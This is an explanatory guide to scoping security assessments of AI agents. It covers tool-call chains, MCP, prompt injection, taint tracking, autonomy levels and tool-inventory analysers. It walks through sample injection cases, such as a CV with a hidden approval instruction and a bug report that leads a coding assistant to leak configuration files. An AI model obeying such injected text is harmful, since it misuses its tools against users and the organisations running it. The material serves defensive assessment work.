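# Scoping Security Assessments of AI Agents and Mapping Chains of Actions

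## How agents turn one action into many

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that reads a file, queries a database or sends an email. The model itself only generates text, and a tool call is its request to run a tool. The result of each call goes back to the model, which picks the next call, so one user request can set off a long series of actions in several systems. A security assessment of an agent aims to identify which series of actions are possible and what harm they could do.

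Definitions of "agent" vary. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, settled for one from Anthropic's Hannah Moran: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, defines an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model for their reasoning. The law firm Reed Smith's summary of that document, *Interagency AI agent guidance*, lists most of what an assessor has to examine: each agent has its own model, input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and output stream.

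### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which is its final answer.

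Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. That one request leads to five tool calls, and the agent chooses its edit based on what the earlier calls returned. Larger tasks can chain dozens of calls, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds before it hands control back to the user.

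The model requests actions, but the harness runs the tools, so a developer can place checks between the request and the action. But a rejected request does not necessarily end the series. In Anthropic's software, the model receives the rejection as if it were a tool result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

What an agent reads can also affect its later actions. Each tool output becomes part of the prompt for every later choice, and the conversation history carries over when the user sends a new message. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Many agents also have a memory store that outlasts the session. An agent can save a note from a document on Monday and retrieve it on Thursday for an unrelated task, when the document itself is no longer in the conversation.

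### How tools reach the agent

Agents get many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that before MCP, every new data source required its own custom connection. The standard has spread widely. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

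A Model Context Protocol (MCP) system consists of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates the clients, and each client communicates with exactly one server. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) states as design principles that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host enforces the boundaries between them.

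That isolation is useful, but it does not keep the servers' data apart once the data reaches the agent. Results from different servers go into the model's prompt, and the model can include something it learned from one server in a request to another. The July 2026 version of the standard makes the model's role in carrying data explicit. The protocol no longer keeps a session, so a server that needs continuity issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The operator of a single server may therefore have a complete record of its own calls and still know nothing about the chain they belonged to. Different parts of the chain may also have different owners. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that the permissions involved may span several systems, services and organisations.

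### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

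In a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Security engineers solved that problem by making the database treat the field strictly as data. David C argues that the same fix may never be available for language models, because a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can induce to misuse them. If the model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

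Injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the hostile text is in content the agent reads, as with the CV. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* treats indirect injection as more serious. A direct attack usually affects only the attacker's own session, whereas an indirect one can take over another user's session and the tools it can use.

It is harder to establish how often this happens. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, and OWASP (2026) says the research behind that edition drew on thousands of real incidents. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP says this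 is because teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but practitioners may instead overrate the threat, and the counts cannot show which explanation is right. OWASP advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. Those limits are worth having even if attacks are rare, because they also limit the damage from mistakes.

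### A support agent, step by step

An AI agent might answer customer support tickets. When a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived, the agent reads the ticket, looks up the customer record using the order number in the ticket, and replies with the delivery date.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, model a run like this as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Each step sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩ records the tool, the arguments it received and the result it returned. For the support agent:

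| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Read ticket | Ticket number | The customer's message |
| s₂ | Look up record | Order number from the message | Name, address, delivery date |
| s₃ | Send reply | Text based on the message and the record | An email leaves the company |

The three steps form an action chain, a sequence of tool calls in which the result of one affects a later one.

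A source is a place where the data under examination enters the agent. Cai and colleagues define it more narrowly, as any tool whose return value may contain content that an attacker controls. Under their definition, the ticket reader is a source because anyone can write a ticket, but the record lookup is a source only if outsiders can change something in the record, such as a delivery note. An assessor tracing confidential data rather than hostile text would count the record lookup as a source even if outsiders couldn't change the record.

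A sink is an operation where the traced data can do harm. Sending the reply is a sink because it can carry private information out of the company. Payments and code execution are other common sinks.

To track influence between source and sink, the assessor needs taint, a mark showing that untrusted content has entered. Cai and colleagues attach it to individual pieces of data, using a label that records which source event produced the data, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. NVIDIA instead marks the whole run, then either blocks sensitive tools or requires fresh authorisation for them. In this example, marking the whole run would mean that every reply needs approval, because every run begins with a ticket. Marking individual data could let some replies through, but somebody would have to work out whether the ticket influenced a given reply, even though the model may have reworded everything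 in it. The ticket can also determine an action without any of its text appearing in the call, as when an angry ticket leads the agent to call an escalation tool. Cai and colleagues call this implicit propagation. In explicit propagation, some of the content survives in the later data.

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The ticket, written by a stranger, crosses one when it enters the company's agent. The record crosses another when it leaves a controlled database and joins the ticket's text in the prompt. The reply crosses a third when the agent sends it.

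### Two meanings of cascading

People who write about agents use "cascade" to mean either the action chain just described, in which a single agent's tool calls lead to further tool calls, or the spread of effects to other agents, systems or organisations. Suppose the support agent's reply wrongly says the parcel is lost. A warehouse agent that monitors the ticket system then ships a replacement, and a supplier's software detects the lower stock and sends more. The support agent's action chain ended after three tool calls, and the replacement and restocking are downstream effects.

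The distinction affects what evidence is available. A log of the agent's run, if someone kept it, can show the whole action chain. There may be no comparable log of what the warehouse and the supplier did, and if the supplier has one, it may have no reason to share it.

Both kinds can begin with an attack or an ordinary error, so an assessment that looks only for attackers would miss some of them. If the customer mistypes the order number, the agent may retrieve a stranger's record and send that person's address to the wrong inbox. An attacker who wanted the address would need the same three calls. OWASP's category of excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 list, covers damaging actions that follow from what Infosecurity Magazine calls "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs". OWASP has a separate category, cascading failures, for the spread between agents.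 Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* describes these failures as starting with "a single fault or malicious event".

### Why a review of each part can miss the chain

Each of the support agent's tools would probably pass inspection on its own, since reading tickets, looking up customers and sending replies are all normal support work. The wrong disclosure happens when the agent uses these tools in sequence.

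Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* explains why the usual controls struggle with chains of tool calls. Filters on prompts and responses catch little of what happens in the tool calls in between. Code scanning checks how a developer built a tool, but cannot predict how a model will combine it with others. Access reviews confirm that each tool has a legitimate purpose, but rarely check whether untrusted content could drive a sequence that links them. Snyk gives the example of a coding assistant that reads public bug reports, fetches files from a repository and can send web requests for testing. A bug report containing instructions to send configuration files to an outside address could turn those three reasonable features into a leak. Snyk's account of rival controls warrants some caution because the company sells a product for this gap, toxic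 flow analysis.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reached much the same view. In a post on the labels that servers attach to tools, they observe that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else is in the session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. They draw on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, a combination of three properties: the agent can read private data, it takes in content from untrusted sources, and it can send information to outsiders. The support agent has all three, each from a different tool. The maintainers note that an agent with unrestricted access to a command line is an exception, because a single injected instruction could make it leak data whatever other tools it has. A review of that one tool ought to catch the risk.

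Component review still has a place. NVIDIA holds that most of the risk lies in the tools, and that analysts should examine the tools' own security separately from the route untrusted data takes to reach them. A sensitive tool may be fairly low-risk if untrusted input clearly cannot reach it, and a highly autonomous agent may be low-risk if it has no sensitive tools and something validates its output before use. Assessment becomes harder when a highly autonomous agent has sensitive tools. NVIDIA grades workflows by autonomy level and notes that when a model can loop and revise its own plan, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Assessors therefore cannot list or run every path beforehand.

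An assessment therefore has to establish what the agent can do, what can influence it, and where the effects of its actions end. The support agent's tools and their permissions determine what it can do, which includes retrieving any record the lookup tool will return, no matter who wrote the ticket. Its influences include the ticket's author, anyone who can edit the record, anything in its memory, and the tool descriptions that servers supply, which are also part of the prompt. The company can learn most of this from its own configuration. To find where the effects end, it also has to know who or what acts on the agent's reply, and some of those recipients will be outside the company's control.

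## Setting the starting scope

An assessor first has to decide how much of an agent's behaviour they can map before it runs. This depends mostly on what chooses the next step. If a developer has fixed the order of steps in code, the assessor can write out every path. If the model chooses each step, there are usually too many paths to write out, and the assessor has to work from the tools and the data instead.

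### NVIDIA's autonomy levels

NVIDIA grades workflows from 0 to 3 by how freely a model determines the path. At levels 0 and 1, the model chooses no steps, so these workflows are not agents in the sense used so far. They still belong in the scale because a product sold as an agent may turn out to be a fixed sequence, which is much easier to assess.

At level 0, one user request leads to one call to one model. NVIDIA's example is its NIM microservice, a packaged model that other software can query. A level 0 version of the support agent would only take a ticket and return a draft reply, so there would be no path to map beyond the request and response.

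At level 1, one request leads to several model calls, in an order that neither the user's input nor the models' outputs can change. NVIDIA's example is a reference design for screening possible drugs. A level 1 support system would always use a model to find the order number in a ticket, look up the record, and use a model again to write the reply. The assessor can check this single path by hand for places where untrusted data reaches a sensitive tool. NVIDIA notes that reordering the steps is often enough to keep the data away from the tool. Reordering would not work here, because the system has to read the ticket before it can reply. The company would have to clean the data instead, perhaps by passing on only the order number and discarding the rest of the ticket.

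At level 2, a model decides at fixed points whether or how to call a tool or another model. NVIDIA's example is a pipeline that retrieves company documents to help a model answer a question. The assessor can't know in advance which branch a request will take, but can list every branch because the workflow has no loops.

At level 3, the model can call tools at any point, revise its own plan and decide when to hand control back to the user. The agent loop described earlier is level 3 unless something else constrains it. NVIDIA's examples include agents that operate a computer and a system that analyses security flaws in packaged software.

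Suppose a level 2 support system first sorts each ticket as a delivery question, a refund request or a complaint, and then chooses whether to reply, escalate or close it. Two decision points with three branches each give 3 × 3 = 9 paths, which fit on one page. Suppose instead that a level 3 agent has ten tools and makes five calls, with a free choice each time. That gives 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences, and a sixth call would make it a million. Many would be pointless in normal work, but the assessor cannot discard them for that reason, because an attacker may want one. The count also leaves out the arguments to each call, such as the order number that determines whose record the support agent retrieves.

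NVIDIA's recommended controls follow from what it is possible to list:

| Level | Paths for one request | Controls NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One model call | Standard security for programming interfaces |
| 1 | One fixed path | Trace the data by hand and order the steps to keep untrusted data out of sensitive tools |
| 2 | Finitely many branches | List the data flows, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |
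| 3 | No practical limit | Trace taint while the agent runs, clean all potentially untrusted data, and consider human approval of sensitive actions |

Real systems often fall between levels. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most company deployments as hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. One of its case studies is a report-drafting system at the accounting firm PwC Singapore, in which three agents work mostly in sequence but can loop back to retrieve more material or restructure a draft. An assessor could easily list the steps in the main sequence. Listing the paths through the loops is harder, but the number of paths is finite if the developers cap the number of repeats and the choices within each one.

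### Autonomy and risk

NVIDIA warns that a higher level makes a system less predictable, so it is harder to work out what untrusted data could affect, but that it does not in itself mean more risk. Most of the risk lies in the tools, so if an agent has no sensitive tools, the main danger in manipulating it is misinformation. However, NVIDIA defines sensitive actions broadly, including anything that requires the user's delegated authority, such as completing a purchase, and anything that makes a physical change, such as setting a thermostat.

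Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, combines the two questions in a single scale for agents that covers both the risk of the tools and the complexity of the workflow. NVIDIA accepts that this gives a quick overall judgement, but prefers separate answers because they support more detailed analysis. IMDA also separates an agent's "action-space", meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy. However, it counts autonomy as a risk factor because it considers a less predictable agent more likely to make errors.

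These positions can be reconciled because NVIDIA is mainly concerned with attackers, whereas IMDA also considers ordinary mistakes, which an agent that plans its own work has more opportunities to make. NVIDIA itself says that keeping malicious data out of tools gets harder with each level. So a level 3 agent with a payment tool is probably riskier than a level 1 system with the same tool. But a level 1 system that makes payments could easily be riskier than a level 3 agent that can only search public web pages, in which case an assessor who went by level alone would examine the less risky one first.

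### Starting from capabilities

On 17 June 2026, after a public consultation in late 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) released *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on AI security. The addendum is written for owners of agentic systems. The owner first identifies and assesses the risks from what the system can do. This includes mapping the system's workflows and finding the points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. The owner then applies controls for the relevant risks across the development lifecycle. CSA illustrates the approach with systems at several levels of autonomy, including coding assistants and client onboarding systems.

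The amount of mapping a system needs depends on the shape of its workflow. *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper* (2025), by CSA and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes linear workflows, in which each action follows directly from the previous one, from branching workflows, in which the agent chooses among tools and data can take several routes. Data becomes harder to follow as the architecture grows more complex and the agent gains tools. IMDA similarly recommends mapping workflows and tracing untrusted data through them because agentic systems can become very complex, and refers readers to CSA's draft addendum for the method. In NVIDIA's terms, most of the mapping effort would go into systems at levels 2 and 3. At level 3, the map can show which tools and data could connect, but not every order in which the agent might use them.

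The capability-based part of CSA's approach comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the agency's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in full. The framework has the assessor examine an agent's components, the design of the wider system, and its capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents connect to each other, what each may access, and what the owner can monitor. A capability is an action the system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources available to it. As GovTech's *Introducing the ARC Framework* explains, the system must have the means to carry out the action, so an agent with access to a command line but no permission to execute commands does not have the capability to run code.

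The framework has thirteen capabilities, including code execution, business transactions, official communication and delegation to other agents. Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than tools, which are too numerous and change too quickly. Several rival products search the web, for example, and a single server from the code-hosting site GitHub can let an agent read proposed changes or commit its own.

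A list of capabilities can also show differences that a list of tools would miss. Under the framework's definition, a support agent that emails customers on the company's behalf without human oversight has the official communication capability. If an employee has to approve every reply, the agent loses that capability, even though it has the same email tool.

The assessor looks up the risks attached to each component, design element and capability in a shared register. Each entry describes where a risk originates, how the system fails and what harm results. The assessor then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood in that organisation, and sets aside those below a threshold the organisation has chosen. The remaining risks need controls, and the organisation has to decide whether it can accept any risk left once those controls are in place.

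Khoo and colleagues apply this to two hypothetical systems. A research assistant that searches the web and compiles reports has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. A coding tool that builds simple web apps for non-programmers has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. Part of that gap reflects the company's caution, since a risk needs a likelihood score of only 3 to count in the coding example, compared with 4 for the research assistant. The number of risks that pass is therefore a poor way to compare systems across organisations, or within one organisation if the threshold has changed.

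The main argument for this approach is that it takes less work. GovTech argues that in-depth assessments do not scale if an organisation has to repeat them for every deployment, configuration change and new capability. Khoo and colleagues add that threat modelling, or working out how an attacker might compromise a system, is highly complex for developers without security training. They include NVIDIA's taint tracing in that criticism.

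Those concerns are reasonable, but a list of capabilities cannot replace a map of action chains. Khoo and colleagues mention risks that arise when capabilities interact, but treat them as a common kind of residual risk, which remains after controls are in place. The support agent's wrong disclosure comes from such an interaction. The evidence for the framework is also thin so far, since both examples are hypothetical and empirical validation is left to future work. CSA's combination of capabilities and workflow mapping seems the better starting point, because the capabilities show which systems deserve close attention and the workflow map shows how those capabilities could combine.

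### Making the system smaller

The owner can also change the system so that there is less to map. IMDA advises giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and making it follow a set procedure where the task allows. In the earlier illustration, removing four of the ten tools would reduce the number of possible five-call sequences from 100,000 to 7,776 (6⁵). This works only if the agent cannot call the removed tools, so IMDA prefers access controls to prompt instructions. An assessor should keep a tool on the map if only a prompt instruction stops the agent from using it.

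Two of IMDA's case studies show how companies have done this. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract information from clients' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and employees make the decisions. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets by itself but does not handle production deployments or security changes, which are among the roughly 10% of requests that Dayos considers too risky.

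### When a vendor runs the agent

These methods are much harder to apply when a customer buys an agent as a service and sees only its inputs and outputs. A customer using the support agent might see a ticket go in and an email come out, but not be able to tell whether the vendor built a fixed sequence (level 1) or a free loop (level 3). The customer can still map its own side, including the data it supplies, the accounts and permissions it grants, and the systems that act on the agent's output. It has to rely on what the vendor discloses for the steps in between.

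Public information leaves much of this gap open. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Only four of the agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. These figures cover what a buyer can find out before signing a contract, and a paying customer may be able to learn more.

IMDA advises customers to ask vendors to disclose the agent's capabilities and how they handle data, since it can otherwise be difficult to know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how the vendor stores the results. Customers should also look for technical features such as access keys with limited permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access history. The logs are probably the most useful item for mapping chains of actions, although they record only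 what the agent has already done. The contract should also cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection. If the vendor's controls are inadequate, IMDA suggests finding or building an alternative, or limiting how the agent is used, for example by withholding sensitive data.

The pharmaceutical company MSD limits the problem by restricting agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own products by default. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents on their own platforms but may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross into other platforms. This restriction gives the customer fewer outside connections to examine, though it does not reveal what happens inside the vendor's system.

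Responsibility for security is usually split as well. In an example from CSA and FAR.AI, one company builds the model and guards against corrupted training data, another supplies the platform and secures the infrastructure, and a third uses the agent and controls its data and privileges. None of them can guarantee the security of the whole system.

The division of duties between provider and customer also varies with the product. Microsoft bases it on whether the customer is using finished software, building on a platform or renting infrastructure. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a newer attempt to establish who is accountable for what. Such agreements are worth having, but they do not give the customer more visibility. A vendor could accept liability for a leak caused by a chain of actions that the customer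 had no way to find.

Red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, can partly make up for the missing map. IMDA includes regular red teaming among the duties of an organisation's security staff, and testers can do some of it through inputs and outputs alone. If a test produces a harmful action, the customer knows that the action is reachable, even if it never learns which steps led there. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. A thousand runs could cover at most 1% of the 100,000 sequences in the earlier illustration, and the customer would not know which 1%. Some harm might also occur inside the vendor's systems without any effect the customer can see. If the vendor later replaces the model or adds a tool, the old results may no longer apply, so the customer also needs to know about such changes.

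## Listing the tools, permissions and data stores

An inventory lists what an agent can use and what can influence it. The rest of the assessment depends on this list, because an assessor cannot trace a path through a tool they don't know about.

### What to record for each tool

An MCP server describes each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, point out that the model chooses tools on this information alone and cannot inspect the code behind them. An assessor needs to know more, including which account the tool runs under, what it can change, and who can rewrite its description. If the company wrote the support agent's record lookup itself and bought the other two tools, the entries might be:

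| | Read ticket | Look up record | Send reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ticket number | Order number | Recipient and text |
| Outputs | The customer's message | Name, address, delivery date | Confirmation of sending |
| Identity and permissions | Support account, can read all tickets | Support account, can read all customer records | Support mailbox, can email any address |
| What it can change | Nothing | Nothing | Sends an email that nobody can recall |
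| Who can alter the description | Ticket software vendor | The company's developers | Email software vendor |

Comparing the tools' inputs and outputs shows which tools could pass data to one another, and an analyser called AgentRaft automates this comparison. The inputs and outputs also provide the arrows for a data flow diagram.

Permissions need their own row because they can't be inferred from a tool's purpose. Each ticket concerns one customer, but the lookup account can read every record. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of MCP tools that handle files, similarly points out that a tool's description can match its code without specifying which directories the tool may reach.

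The last row matters because the email vendor could change how the agent behaves by rewording a description, without editing any code or filing a ticket.

### Deciding which tools are sensitive

NVIDIA counts a tool as sensitive if it involves delegated authority or physical change. The support agent's reply tool meets this test because it sends email, one of NVIDIA's examples.

The record lookup is harder to classify. If it runs with the login of the employee who started the agent, it uses that person's delegated authority. If it runs under a company service account, arguably no user has delegated anything, yet the addresses are just as private. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers tools that can read, write, transmit or act on external authority and would probably include the lookup. The broader definition seems safer for an agent that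 handles private data, but it narrows the work less, since it covered almost four in five of the tools examined in the study.

### Memory, documents, skills and other agents

Tools are only part of the inventory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a format called Agent-BOM for recording the rest alongside them. The name comes from the software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program. Agent-BOM is a graph:

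B_S = (A, V, E, α)

Here S is the system, A is the set of agents, V is the set of nodes, E is the set of directed edges between nodes, and α attaches security attributes to nodes and edges. One layer of nodes describes what exists before the agent runs:

| Node | What it records | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identity, role, configuration and policy limits | The agent that answers tickets |
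| Code | Implementation, libraries and framework | The harness |
| Model | The model or model service | The model the company pays for |
| Prompt | Standing instructions and task templates | Rules for replying to customers |
| Tool | External tools and interfaces | Ticket reader, record lookup, email |
| Skill | Modules that a developer or framework has packaged | A refund procedure |
| Long-term memory | Stores that persist across tasks | Notes on earlier tickets |

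A second layer describes a particular run, including the content that came from outside, the agent's goals and decisions, and its actions and their results. Edges connect all of this. One might record that the agent loads the email tool, another that an action invoked the tool, and another that the agent wrote a note to memory. Edges between agents record messages, delegated tasks and shared memory. Attributes include an item's source, trust level and integrity, whether a user confirmed an action, and whether a message between agents was authentic.

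This format suits some parts of an inventory less well. Li and colleagues collect the configuration of document stores in advance, but a retrieved document appears in the graph only when it enters a run. Credentials have no node type of their own, and identities and roles can be separate nodes or attributes of other nodes, so an assessor who wants to list access keys has to decide where to record them. Li and colleagues' list of attributes also omits who may edit a tool's description.

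Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, a platform whose agents can use files, memory, skills and email, and can message each other. They took the first layer from code, configuration files and tool metadata, and the second from logs and from recording code added at key points. They then staged four attacks that together covered all ten risks in OWASP's list for agents, and traced each one through the graph from its entry point to the harm. These cases show that the format can represent such attacks, but they don't measure its error rate in ordinary use. Li and colleagues also warn that the graph will be incomplete if the platform logs too little. Before launch, an assessor can fill in only the first layer.

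### Finding tools in source code

An owner who has the agent's code can automate part of the listing. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source analyser that recognises 12 code patterns marking a function as a tool, such as the "@tool" label that some agent frameworks use. The analyser searches for dangerous operations, such as running code or querying a database, and checks whether input to the function could reach them. It gives a finding inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because the tool's input may come from a model.

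The score determines whether the assessor sees the finding. Agent Audit marks findings that score 0.92 or more for immediate action, shows those from 0.60 as warnings and those from 0.30 as information, and suppresses the rest. If the code appears to check or clean the input, the analyser multiplies the score by 0.20. A finding inside a tool would then score 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and be suppressed, even if the check was poor, unless another adjustment raised the score.

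Agent Audit also checks nine formats of MCP configuration file for overly broad file access, unverified servers, exposed secrets and missing authentication. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms. However, Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, so Agent Audit may do worse on other people's code. It follows data only within a single function, and for JavaScript and TypeScript it does little more than match text patterns.

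Agent Audit reports flaws, so an inventory based on its results may omit a sensitive tool that has no apparent flaw. Its "inspect" command suits an inventory better because it connects to a running MCP server and lists the registered tools without executing them.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, starts from sensitive operations instead of flaws. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, searches code for operations such as running commands, accessing files, making network requests, controlling a browser and calling external tools. For each operation o, it tries to fill in seven fields:

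C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

Seven attributes describe an operation: its relevance to the agent (R), the source of its data (S), evidence that the source affects the operation (D), any trust boundary the data crosses (T), privileges (P), possible guards such as an allowlist (G), and the type of external effect (E).

Cui ran AgentSecGraph on 67 public repositories and found 23,866 candidate operations in 65 of them. The analyser recovered evidence that a source affects the operation for 41.15% of candidates and a possible guard for 12.88%. It found explicit signs of an agent framework for only 3.14%, and no evidence of privileges for any of them. An assessor using it would therefore still have to check the deployed system to establish which account each operation runs under.

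These candidates are places to check, and most may be harmless. Cui reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had guards or other constraints that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. The sample was not random, so it cannot show what share of the 23,866 candidates are dangerous. Cui also gives no precision or recall figure for the search.

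Coverage also varies by type of operation. AgentSecGraph linked 84.14% of file-writing operations to a data source, but only 11.28% of external tool calls, which matter most for action chains. It traces data only locally, works less well outside Python, and can miss tools that a program registers while running.

### Getting the list from a running server

An MCP server also returns its tool list when a client requests it. Tan and colleagues built SandScope, which starts servers, requests their tool lists and makes test calls. They tried it on 100 popular repositories and completed a basic scan of only 35. SandScope could not identify how to run 9 repositories. Another 31 failed at start-up, 19 failed to build, and 6 failed or timed out during a call. The scan succeeded for 28 of 42 dedicated MCP servers, but for only 7 of 49 repositories that merely contained some MCP code.

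SandScope found 539 tools from the 35 servers that ran. For the 36 repositories whose servers did not run, it searched the source code for tool registrations and found another 588, for a total of 1,127 tools from 71 repositories. Of these, 886 had at least one security-sensitive declared capability. The most common was network access, with 500 tools, followed by file access with 204, and 62 tools were labeled as able to run commands or processes. SandScope assigns these labels from the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and Tan and colleagues do not measure how often the labels are right.

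A small comparison supports using both methods. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested source code analysis and analysis of running servers on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Analysis of the running servers detected all nine. Source code analysis gave a risk score of zero to a JavaScript server that could execute arbitrary code, while analysis of the running server gave it the highest score of the nine. Running an unknown server is risky, however, so Tan and colleagues recommend isolating it from the rest of the computer.

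### Descriptions that do not match the code

An inventory that copies tool descriptions will also copy their mistakes. Tan and colleagues ran 33 of the 35 working repositories again with more varied calls, and compared each one's declared ability to contact outside services with the network activity they saw:

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contact declared | 5 | 14 |
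| Not declared | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories with declared but unobserved activity may have needed different arguments or a login. The four with undeclared activity are more worrying, although SandScope may have mislabelled some of them. In one, a configuration tool with no declared network access tried to connect to an outside host.

Some tools in the same runs also returned data that an assessor might not expect. Tan and colleagues placed recognisable marker values in files, server settings and tool arguments, and the markers appeared in tool results in 12 of the 33 repositories. Some tools only repeated their input in an error message, but one returned a value from the server's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys.

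Shi and colleagues measured mismatches on a larger scale. Their checker collects each tool's description and code, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It prompts a language model to judge whether the two are consistent, then whether they are inconsistent, and uses a third prompt to settle any disagreement. It flagged 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and another 2,170 tools had no description.

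In the most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, the description listed functions that the code did not provide. About a quarter of cases involved undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's query to a profile and reports it to an analytics service. Exaggerated descriptions add functions to an inventory that the agent doesn't have, but undeclared side effects are the worse problem because the inventory then omits something the agent can do.

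The checker probably misses more mismatches than its reported accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues report 96% precision and 97.46% recall on 400 hand-checked tools. The checker had flagged half of those tools, but only about 11% of all the tools it judged. It had wrongly passed 5 of the other 200. If that 2.5% error rate held for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 378 mismatches and correctly found about 1,831, so its recall would be about 83%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors, but an assessor should not treat a pass as proof that a description is complete.

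### Inherited credentials

A tool may use the authority of a different account from the one named in its configuration file. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server often holds the credentials for the system behind it. Requests reach that system under the server's identity, with nothing to show which agent or person made them. Many servers obtain authorisation once and keep it, so anyone who calls the server later gets the same access.

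Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) either had no authorisation or cached or reused it without tying it to the caller. This matters less when a server accepts calls only from a single agent on a single computer than when anybody on the network can call it.

If a manager logs in while setting up the support agent's record lookup and the server keeps that login, the lookup for every ticket runs with the manager's access, even if the inventory lists "support account". The assessor therefore has to find out whose credentials the server holds, what they allow, and who else can call the server. Cui could not recover any privileges through code analysis, which suggests that it is unlikely to answer these questions.

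### Changes after approval

Even an accurate inventory can go out of date while the agent is running. An MCP server can add tools or redefine existing ones. The protocol includes a notification for these changes, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that the protocol does not require the user to approve the tools again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists other changes that can follow an approval: a server can move to another address, run different code behind the same description, start using a compromised library, or change in steps too small to notice.

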